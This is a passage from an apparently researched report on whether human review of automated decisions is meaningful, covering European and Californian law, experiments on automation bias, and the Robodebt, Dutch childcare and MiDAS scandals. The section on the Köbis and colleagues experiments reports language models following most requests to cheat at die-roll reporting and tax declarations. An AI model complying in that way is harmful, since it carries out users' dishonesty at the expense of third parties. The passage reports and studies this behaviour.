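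### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 22 does not list the conditions that make human involvement meaningful. The 2017 guidelines require the person involved to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), draft guidance that the Dutch authority put out for public consultation, is much more detailed, and five requirements can be drawn from it.

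| Requirement | What the guidance asks for | How the benefits agency could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Access to all relevant facts, including ones the program lacks | The official sees the £1,900 but not the payslip |
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject and a general understanding of the program | The official does not know that the program counts wages in the month of payment |
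| Time | Enough for the decision in question, with no fixed minimum | A quota of 400 notices a day leaves 72 seconds for each |
| Authority | Permission to overrule the program and a practical way to do so | Only the supplier can cancel a notice |
| Use of that authority | Actually overruling the program when necessary | The official approves every notice |

An organisation can meet most of these requirements and still have a reviewer who can't correct mistakes. The guidance describes a manager who receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it names the wrong person. She may have the information, competence and time to correct it, but nobody has shown her how to change the system. An algorithm might flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late when he had been at the dentist. A reviewer could correct this quickly, but only if she can see his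 calendar or ask him.

The last requirement is the hardest to assess. Suppose 2% of the agency's notices are wrong, and an official who has reviewed 5,000 of them has stopped none. About 100 wrong notices have probably got past her, which is strong evidence that her review achieves nothing. But if she had stopped 100 notices at random, only about two of those would have been wrong. A regulator therefore needs to know which notices she stopped as well as how many. The Dutch authority suggests asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the program's answer, and mixing in random cases that the program did not select.

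The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published final guidance in July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), repeats that human intervention must be more than symbolic and warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The guidance is practical advice, not legislation, and the draft says that not every question will apply to every process. A very short review might satisfy the law if the decision is simple, but giving a reviewer 72 seconds to work out whether a rule covers back pay would be hard to defend.

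The authority has also applied the standard to public bodies. In a letter of August 2025 about selecting people as risks, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) said that significant consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, acknowledged the authority's concern that such intervention did not always take place, or that the administration could not yet show that it had. As in the Amsterdam case, an institution that has no record of what its staff did can have trouble meeting this standard even when they open the files.

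The standard can also make the reviewer a convenient person to blame. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of the consultation, records that several respondents asked how to keep responsibility for the whole process from falling on her. According to the draft guidance, reviewers may hesitate to overrule a program if they expect harsh punishment for mistakes. An official with real authority to stop notices would soon let them all through if her agency reprimanded her each time she stopped one wrongly.

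### Influence on the result or moral reflection

These laws do not require moral reflection. If an official read the care worker's payslip and confirmed the debt without considering whether the rule is fair, the decision would not be solely automated, because the official would still have had meaningful influence on it. The legal standard requires deliberate judgement about the case and the power to change the result.

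The draft Dutch guidance comes closest to asking more of the human involved. It says that writers have tried to describe what people add to a decision, using terms such as empathy, conscience and moral ability, and that human discretion may protect human dignity. But it treats the morality of the decision itself as a separate matter. It warns that focusing on the details of human review could hide a larger problem, such as an inherently unethical decision or a morally wrong use of an algorithm. An organisation should consider those possibilities whether or not its reviewers do their jobs properly.

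One practical reason the law stops short of requiring moral reflection from reviewers is that an official who is allowed to correct a program's mistakes is not necessarily allowed to depart from the law the program applies. If the back-pay rule is in a statute, she must follow it even if she thinks it is cruel. A legislature could give her a hardship clause, as Bovens and Zouridis recommend, but Article 22 does not require one.

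The EU's AI Act of 2024 is similarly limited, in that nobody has to ask the human overseer whether a system's goal is right. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an overseer may have to think about discrimination, for example.

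Article 27 of the act comes closer to requiring moral reflection. It requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. If officials take this assessment seriously, they will reflect on whether the system ought to be used as planned, which is system-level judgement. But they could also treat it as a form to fill in, and people reviewing individual cases could not make up for that.

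Article 14 is broader than the GDPR rule in one way and narrower in another. The National Law Review notes that a system used in recruitment or performance evaluation may count as high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision, so a company can't avoid the oversight requirements by having a manager decide. But the AI Act applies only to AI systems, and a program that just follows rules written by people probably isn't one. The care worker's notice might therefore fall outside the act, although the GDPR would still cover it. The duties for systems in areas such as employment and public benefits will not apply until 2 December 2027.

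### Where the human comes in under newer laws

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22's prohibition on 5 February 2026. The act generally permits significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, but keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data such as health records. It defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, though ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

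A British agency may therefore send the care worker the unread notice if it tells her about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A person judges individual cases only after the decision, and only for people who ask. PPC Land reports that, in research by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention. If claimants in Britain are similarly unaware, many will pay debts they could have challenged.

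The European Commission proposed a similar change in the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. It would also clarify that an organisation may rely solely on automated decisions even if a human could have made them. This would make the exception for contracts easier to use. At present, a platform that claims it needs to automate suspensions to perform its contracts faces the obvious objection that an employee could review them. The change was still a proposal in August 2026, and Rijo described the existing restriction as current law in October.

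California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules apply to decisions about employment, including dismissal, and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology doesn't count as doing so if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions closely match three of the five requirements in the Dutch guidance. The rules don't specify how long the person must spend, although someone with only a few seconds could hardly do the analysis.

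### Is a human decision becoming a human right?

Governments and regional bodies that together govern most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the rule. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them. However, many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which the care worker cannot enforce.

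The paper distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right to exclude machines from certain kinds of decision. A government can endorse the right to contest while automating every decision it makes. The care worker would have to know about her notice to contest it, and about the program to opt out of it. An exclusion would protect her without her doing anything.

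The same paper warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear, and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. Suppose an official has full authority to cancel the care worker's debt and spends 20 minutes on the case, but relies on a language model's summary of the file. If the summary leaves out the dates on the payslip, she decides without the one fact that matters. The Dutch requirement of access to all relevant facts would help only if someone noticed the omission.

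In *From digital rights to international human rights*, published in December 2023, the international law scholar Yuval Shany argued that the right to a human decision is well on its way to becoming a universal human right. He defines a human right as one that belongs to everyone, cannot be taken away, and creates duties for states. He thinks new human rights typically gain recognition through moral arguments, an analysis of the problem they address, and broad political support. The moral arguments for this right concern dignity, arbitrary power, discrimination, and people's inability to take part in decisions about them. As evidence of political support, he points to laws on several continents. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject certain solely automated decisions, and an African Union convention containing the right came into force in 2023.

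Shany's evidence establishes that many governments accept the general idea, but it is less clear that they accept the same right. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty that he cites, protects people from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration", which emphasises hearing the person more than having a human decide. Article 22 lets people give up its main protection by explicit consent, though they keep the right to human intervention. Allowing this consent fits poorly with a right that cannot be taken away. He acknowledges that laws differ on which decisions are covered, how much human involvement they require, and whether people get a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.

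Political support also doesn't answer Huq's and Adams-Prassl's objection that the right may not achieve its claimed purposes. Since Shany wrote, Britain has replaced its prohibition with safeguards that include human review on request, and the European Commission wants to loosen the EU's prohibition. Kenya's data regulator now requires that people be able to contest automated decisions before a human who can reverse them. If a universal right emerges, it may well be a right to challenge a machine's decision before a person rather than to have a person decide in the first place.

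## Do human reviewers exercise judgement over automated outputs?

A right to appeal a machine's decision to a person is of little use if that person simply repeats the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a main way to reduce the risks of AI systems. But reviewers may accept outputs they should have rejected, or reject good outputs because they distrust the program, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

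Governments came to rely on human review without much evidence that it worked. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, used in criminal justice and child protection. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others stressed officials' freedom to depart from a program's advice, and the strictest required meaningful human involvement. The documents rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight required, and Green concluded from the research then available that people mostly could not.

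He thought this made the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because an agency could defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who supervised it, then blame the official when something went wrong. He proposed that before using an algorithm, agencies should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. People would then exercise much of their judgement on the system rather than on individual cases. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, also warns against assuming that operators know what to do, can do it and have suitable intentions.

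### Following advice selectively

Experiments on public decisions have not always found automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 members of the public followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

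A second experiment, with 904 members of the public, had the same result. This time the researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A reviewer who does this uses her own judgement, but in a way that makes the decisions worse.

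The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither tendency. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Alternatively, civil servants might be better at such decisions than the public, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The comparison with an expert also doesn't rule out excessive trust, since people might give too much weight to both kinds of advice.

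*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a program that discriminated. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

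Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw them from a "generic" program that used both. The generic program strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic program as readily as the fair one, but did not follow either very closely. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. The recommendations still affected whom they chose. People deciding alone tended to favour women, while those using the fair program showed no such preference and those using the generic one discriminated against women. The fair program did not reduce bias over nationality.

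Frequent overruling is poor evidence that reviewers are correcting a program's bias. The professionals constantly overruled the generic program, but their decisions still moved in the direction it favoured. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the same experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The setting was artificial, since the professionals knew only six facts about each applicant and earned about €4 to €6. In a real interview, they might have learned something that justified overruling the program.

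### When review adds errors

Reviewers who often overrule a program can do more harm than good, because most programs in use are right most of the time. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer reads them all and corrects 20 of the 50, but she also overturns 38 of the 950 correct decisions, or 4%. There are now 68 errors, including the 30 she missed and the 38 she introduced. The total would have stayed at 50 if she had wrongly overturned only 20 correct decisions, or about 2.1%.

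The more accurate the program is, the smaller her margin. If she always catches 40% of the errors, the break-even points are as follows.

| Program's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Wrongful overturns that cancel out the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
| 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) |

This arithmetic counts all errors equally, as does Huq's argument against appeals. But some errors do more harm than others, so a reviewer who makes an agency's decisions less accurate may still make them less harmful.

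*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do, the shortfall was 0.27.

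A great deal depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own by 0.54. One research team found both patterns using the same interface, the same pool of participants and programs of equal accuracy:

| Task | Program alone | People alone | Together |
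|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 1,000 cases, involving a human would add 40 errors to the program's work on hotel reviews and remove 170 from its work on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, and that people who are worse than the program don't know which of its answers to reject.

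This is a problem for laws that require human review to improve accuracy, because review helps most when the program is worse at the job than the people checking it. An agency would then have little reason to use the program except to save money. But if the law requires a person to decide for another reason, such as respect, the relevant comparison is between people using the program and people working alone, and people usually do better with the program.

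The averages hide large differences between experiments, whose participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. In most of the experiments, the person and the program each made the whole decision. Only three gave them separate parts of the task in advance, and the gain in these was not statistically significant. At the benefits agency, dividing the work might mean that the program matches records while an official decides what to do about payments that don't fit the month. These experiments don't show whether that would work better than having her check the program's finished notices.

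Reviewers also differ greatly. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better, and seemed more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. An agency could learn a lot by finding out which of its reviewers outperform its algorithm, although it would need reliable data on outcomes.

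### Screeners who overrode the wrong scores

The best evidence that ordinary officials can catch a program's mistakes comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016, the county introduced a program that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The screen labels the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

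The county later discovered that a technical fault had distorted some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate what the scores should have been and examine what the call workers had done. Nobody could ethically have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant deliberately showing officials false scores about children at risk.

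Call workers paid attention to the program but did not follow it blindly. They investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label before the program arrived, and 71% afterwards. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those labelled by mistake.

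The corrected score is only another estimate by the same program, so the call workers' agreement with it does not prove they were right. The results of the home visits are more persuasive. Social workers who visited families with displayed scores from 11 to 15 opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers seem to have found real signs of need that the faulty score had missed.

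Call workers were less good at recognising scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable correction of these scores outside the highest range. Call workers may notice an overlooked danger more easily than an exaggerated one. That would be bad for someone like the care worker, who was wrongly accused.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two features of the work probably helped. Call workers could hear the allegation and look up the original records, so they had the correct information when the program did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The benefits agency's officials might do as well if they could see payslips and had experience of assessing income. But staff who join after automation may never get that experience, so an agency could lose its ability to catch errors as its older officials retire.

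### Reviewing language models

A language model can give reviewers a fluent argument instead of a score, which may make its mistakes harder to spot. In a randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so the doctors who could consult it had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them.

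Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite danger, that doctors will follow wrong advice, in a trial in Pakistan. They gave 44 doctors six cases with advice from a language model, and planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors' diagnostic accuracy averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. So doctors may follow a model's wrong advice as well as ignore its correct advice, and training does not reliably prevent this. The trial was small, however, and the doctors did not examine real patients.

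People have been more useful when steering AI agents, which carry out a series of actions such as filling in web forms. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three such systems in which agents performed better with a person involved than on their own. A user knows what she wants and can supply facts the agent lacks, whereas an official reviewing a finished notice may have only what the program shows her. The results also depend on how capable the agents are, and Vaccaro and colleagues' findings suggest that the advantage of involving a person could shrink or reverse as agents improve.

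### What changes a reviewer's performance

Workload matters because reviewers need time to find contrary evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewers start rubber-stamping when they must approve too many decisions individually. Having someone watch for exceptions takes less work, but depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Reviewing only overall results takes even less, but the reviewer notices harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining these arrangements and reserving individual approval for decisions that are high-stakes or affect vulnerable people.

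A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its outputs and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 outputs. The paper also cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, so how much people can check already matters in practice.

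If reviewers see only some of the outputs, it also matters which ones they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, makes this point after an exploratory experiment with one model and one task. The care worker's notice might never reach an official, because her back pay looked like ordinary wages.

*Forming a view first* can make people less dependent on the program. In a nutrition experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think harder, including having them decide before they saw the AI system's advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective designs, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. An official with 72 seconds for each notice would probably have neither the time nor the inclination to work this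 way.

*Explanations* have helped less than many designers hoped. They made no significant difference across Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, and neither did showing how confident the program was. In maze-solving experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), explanations reduced over-reliance on an AI system when they made its answer easier to check, which may explain why results vary. A paragraph on why £640 is owed may sound convincing without helping the official check the figure, but the official would know exactly what to look for if told that the program had no information about when the wages were earned.

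*Having to justify oneself* also helps, under certain conditions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research with the same result and suggest that this effect matters for people whose decisions are visible to the public, such as judges.

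A review of research on accountability by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) explains why human reviewers don't always exercise judgement. They found that people think more self-critically if they know, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know. It also helps if that audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how they decided rather than in the outcome. People tend to agree with their audience if they already know what it thinks, and to defend their decision if they have already committed to it.

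If an official at the benefits agency knows that a tribunal might ask how she checked a notice, she has a reason to open the file. If she answers only to a manager who wants debts confirmed, she has a reason to confirm them, and holding her accountable could make her judgement worse. Defenders of the instrumental claim usually argue that judgement improves accountability. These studies suggest that accountability can also improve judgement, since the right kind of forum can get people to exercise judgement they would otherwise have avoided. They also imply that the agency should tell her about the tribunal before she decides, since an inquiry she learns about only afterwards may produce little except excuses.

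### Accuracy and moral reflection

Almost all of these experiments measure accuracy against a known right answer, but normative questions, such as how to treat back pay, don't have one. In most of these studies, an official would get full marks for confirming the care worker's debt because the rule plainly covered it, even if she never wondered whether the rule was fair. She would lose marks for delaying the notice and asking the designers to reconsider the rule, although this is what defenders of reflective officials hope for.

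The experiments also rarely examine how well reviewers can account for their decisions afterwards. Skitka and colleagues told students that they would have to justify themselves, but then measured how well they flew. A tribunal would want to know whether an official's explanation described what she had considered and answered the claimant's objection. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that attention to the reviewer has left out the person under review, who needs room to understand, question and reshape the decision. Even if the review were accurate, the care worker could still have nobody to discuss the decision with.

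Much of the research was also done in conditions very different from those in offices like the agency's. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical work on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies in which people check outputs in artificial tasks. The experiment in *Beyond accuracy* did not observe what reviewers did.

The closest evidence on moral reflection comes from interviews and workshops that Gaudeul and colleagues held with 13 of the professionals in their study. These participants distinguished their own biases from those of their employers and of society, so they could see that an organisation's preferences might be unfair. But they saw their job as representing the employer, expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for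 clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI system, which would have to come from those same employers. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and people may behave better or worse than they say they would.

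## Do institutions behave worse when decisions are delegated to machines?

If most officials are as loyal to their employers as the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed, an institution might lose little by replacing them with programs. The opposing view is that even fairly obedient people restrain misconduct, because some managers hesitate to give a dishonest order and some staff refuse to carry one out. Experiments can test whether people have this effect, but the best evidence on whether they have it in government departments comes from schemes that went wrong.

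### Cheating through a program

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on people who could profit from a lie. Most used a standard honesty test in which participants see a die roll, report a number and earn that many cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

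In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. Some gave the program rules for which number to report for each possible roll. Others picked one of three sets of example reports to train it on: an honest set, one with some inflated reports, or one in which every report was a six. The rest set its goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the second study, 801 participants could choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The two studies gave almost the same results.

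| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Writing rules for a program | 75% |
| Choosing examples to train it | 50% |
| Setting it a goal | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think most people avoid cheating because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without stating it. That explains the low figures for examples and goals, which they had predicted. They had not expected honesty to fall among people who wrote rules, because a rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6" states the lie explicitly. Delegating the task seems to weaken honesty even then. The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect, though, because anyone who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy counted as partly dishonest.

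In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. A further 975 people received the instructions and earned more if they followed them, but when told to cheat fully, many reported the rolls honestly. The four models tested were much more likely to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. The pattern held when the researchers gave the machines instructions meant for humans, and the humans instructions meant for machines.

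The researchers then repeated the study with a task about tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. This time, participants did ask machines to be slightly more dishonest, telling them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human assistants. The models complied less often than before, with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human assistants complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating.

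Machines' greater obedience could lead to much more cheating even if nobody becomes greedier. In the die-roll study, 55 of the 390 people, or 14%, asked the machine to cheat fully. At that rate, 1,000 people would make about 140 such requests. Human assistants would carry out about 56 of them at the 40% compliance rate, and machines about 133 at a rate of 95%.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls and came at the end of the user's request. An institution that relied on such warnings would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and forbid it separately, which is difficult for the same reason that nobody can list every exception to a parking rule. Developers have since replaced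 all four models, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

The experiments tested whether individuals would cheat for a few cents when nobody would question them. An official who sets a rule on back pay gains nothing personally, and may have to defend the rule before a tribunal. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. The results still suggest that it matters how an institution instructs its programs. A manager who orders a system to "maximise recoveries" never has to think about part-time workers whose employers pay late. If she must approve a written rule that counts back pay as income in the month it arrives, both she and a forum can see what she is doing.

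### Whether people are angrier at a person than at a program

Wrongdoing is more likely to come before a forum if it makes people angry. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested whether people react differently to the same injustice when a machine commits it. In their story, an audit finds that a technology company hires almost no women as software engineers, because the first stage of screening gives women lower ratings than men. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others read that a self-learning program did.

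In the main experiment, 770 Americans rated their outrage from 0 to 100, averaging 73 for the specialist and 61 for the program. They also rated the specialist as more prejudiced, by 75 to 59, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. In other experiments, participants were less likely to hold the company responsible, or legally liable, when its program had discriminated. They also gave companies less credit when a program reduced inequality.

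The first 240 participants showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants until a result appears can produce false findings, but the researchers registered the extension in advance and found the same effect in five further experiments, including one with 1,503 people in Britain.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports a conflicting result. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict is unlikely to come from rival camps of researchers. People's views of machine prejudice may depend on details of the scenario they are given.

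Even if the gap in outrage is real, people who rate their outrage at 61 out of 100 are still angry, probably enough to complain. A larger obstacle is that people may not know they were treated unfairly. The experiments leave this out, because every participant learned from an audit that the company had treated women unfairly. The care worker has only her own notice, so she doesn't know how many other people the agency has treated the same way, and she may assume she made a mistake on her form.

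### Three schemes that accused people wrongly

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a mistake much like the one in the care worker's case. People on welfare had to report their income every fortnight. From 2015, the government compared their reports with tax records, which often gave only a total for the year. It divided that total by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she received benefits in the second half. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000.

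Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year, and in many of them they asked employers for payslips. The automated version, Robodebt, began in 2016 and left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old. If they did not, the system usually relied on the average. It sent up to 20,000 letters a week. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

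In the Netherlands, the tax administration demanded childcare benefit back from parents whom it suspected of fraud or who could not document their costs. It read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid the last few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be more than €10,000. A self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials checked the high-risk ones by hand. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully factored in whether applicants were Dutch nationals. In December of that year, a parliamentary committee published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

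Michigan introduced its system, MiDAS, in October 2013 to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. Some arose only because the program had spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. MiDAS sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and if nobody answered within ten days it could record a finding of fraud. The person then owed the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000.

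| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or model | Yearly income averaged over fortnights | All-or-nothing repayment, with a model to select applications | Mismatched records, with silence treated as fraud |
| Human judgement | Mostly removed from checking income | Kept for high-risk applications | Removed from most fraud findings |
| Who raised the alarm | Recipients, staff, journalists, lawyers and a tribunal member | Parents' lawyers, an in-house lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | Claimants and their lawyers, later state auditors |
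| Time to correction | Nearly three years after the first public complaints | About five years after lawyers first objected | Just under two years for automatic findings, much longer for compensation |
| Scale of harm | About 433,000 people | More than 40,000 parents whom the government has recognised as victims | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud |

Michigan's figures allow a rough comparison between fraud findings made with and without people. When the agency reviewed its findings from those years, it found that 85% of the roughly 40,200 made by the program alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,600 in which staff took some part. This is some evidence that staff prevented some errors, although the agency may have given them different kinds of case. But 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud findings, and an agency with that record needs to do much more than involve staff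 in its decisions.

### An assessment that the assessor cannot change

Three years after the royal commission reported, Australians were arguing about another algorithm. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government support older people get to live at home. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an assessor first interviews the person, using a questionnaire built from 11 established tests. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a second algorithm sets the person's place in the queue. A mistake of one funding level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000.

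Assessors cannot replace either result, even if they think it is clinically wrong, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*. This was a late change, as HelloCare (2025) reports that official guidance in May 2025 had let them adjust results. The government's reason for removing this power was consistency. That deserves some weight, given how differently American judges treated similar asylum seekers, but an algorithm is only worth following consistently if its levels match what people need. Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had compared the levels with the care that had worked well for similar people. The designers had relied on experts' estimates instead. Lynda Henderson, one of the designers, said she felt "fury" at what had become of the tool.

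Officials have described the human role in different ways. An official wrote in an internal email in October 2025 that human delegates would in practice decide the funding level (released under freedom of information law by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026). A month later, the department's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) described those decisions as automated. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in July 2026 that a second human being "has to sign off" on the result (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). If that person cannot change the funding level, the decision is still solely automated.

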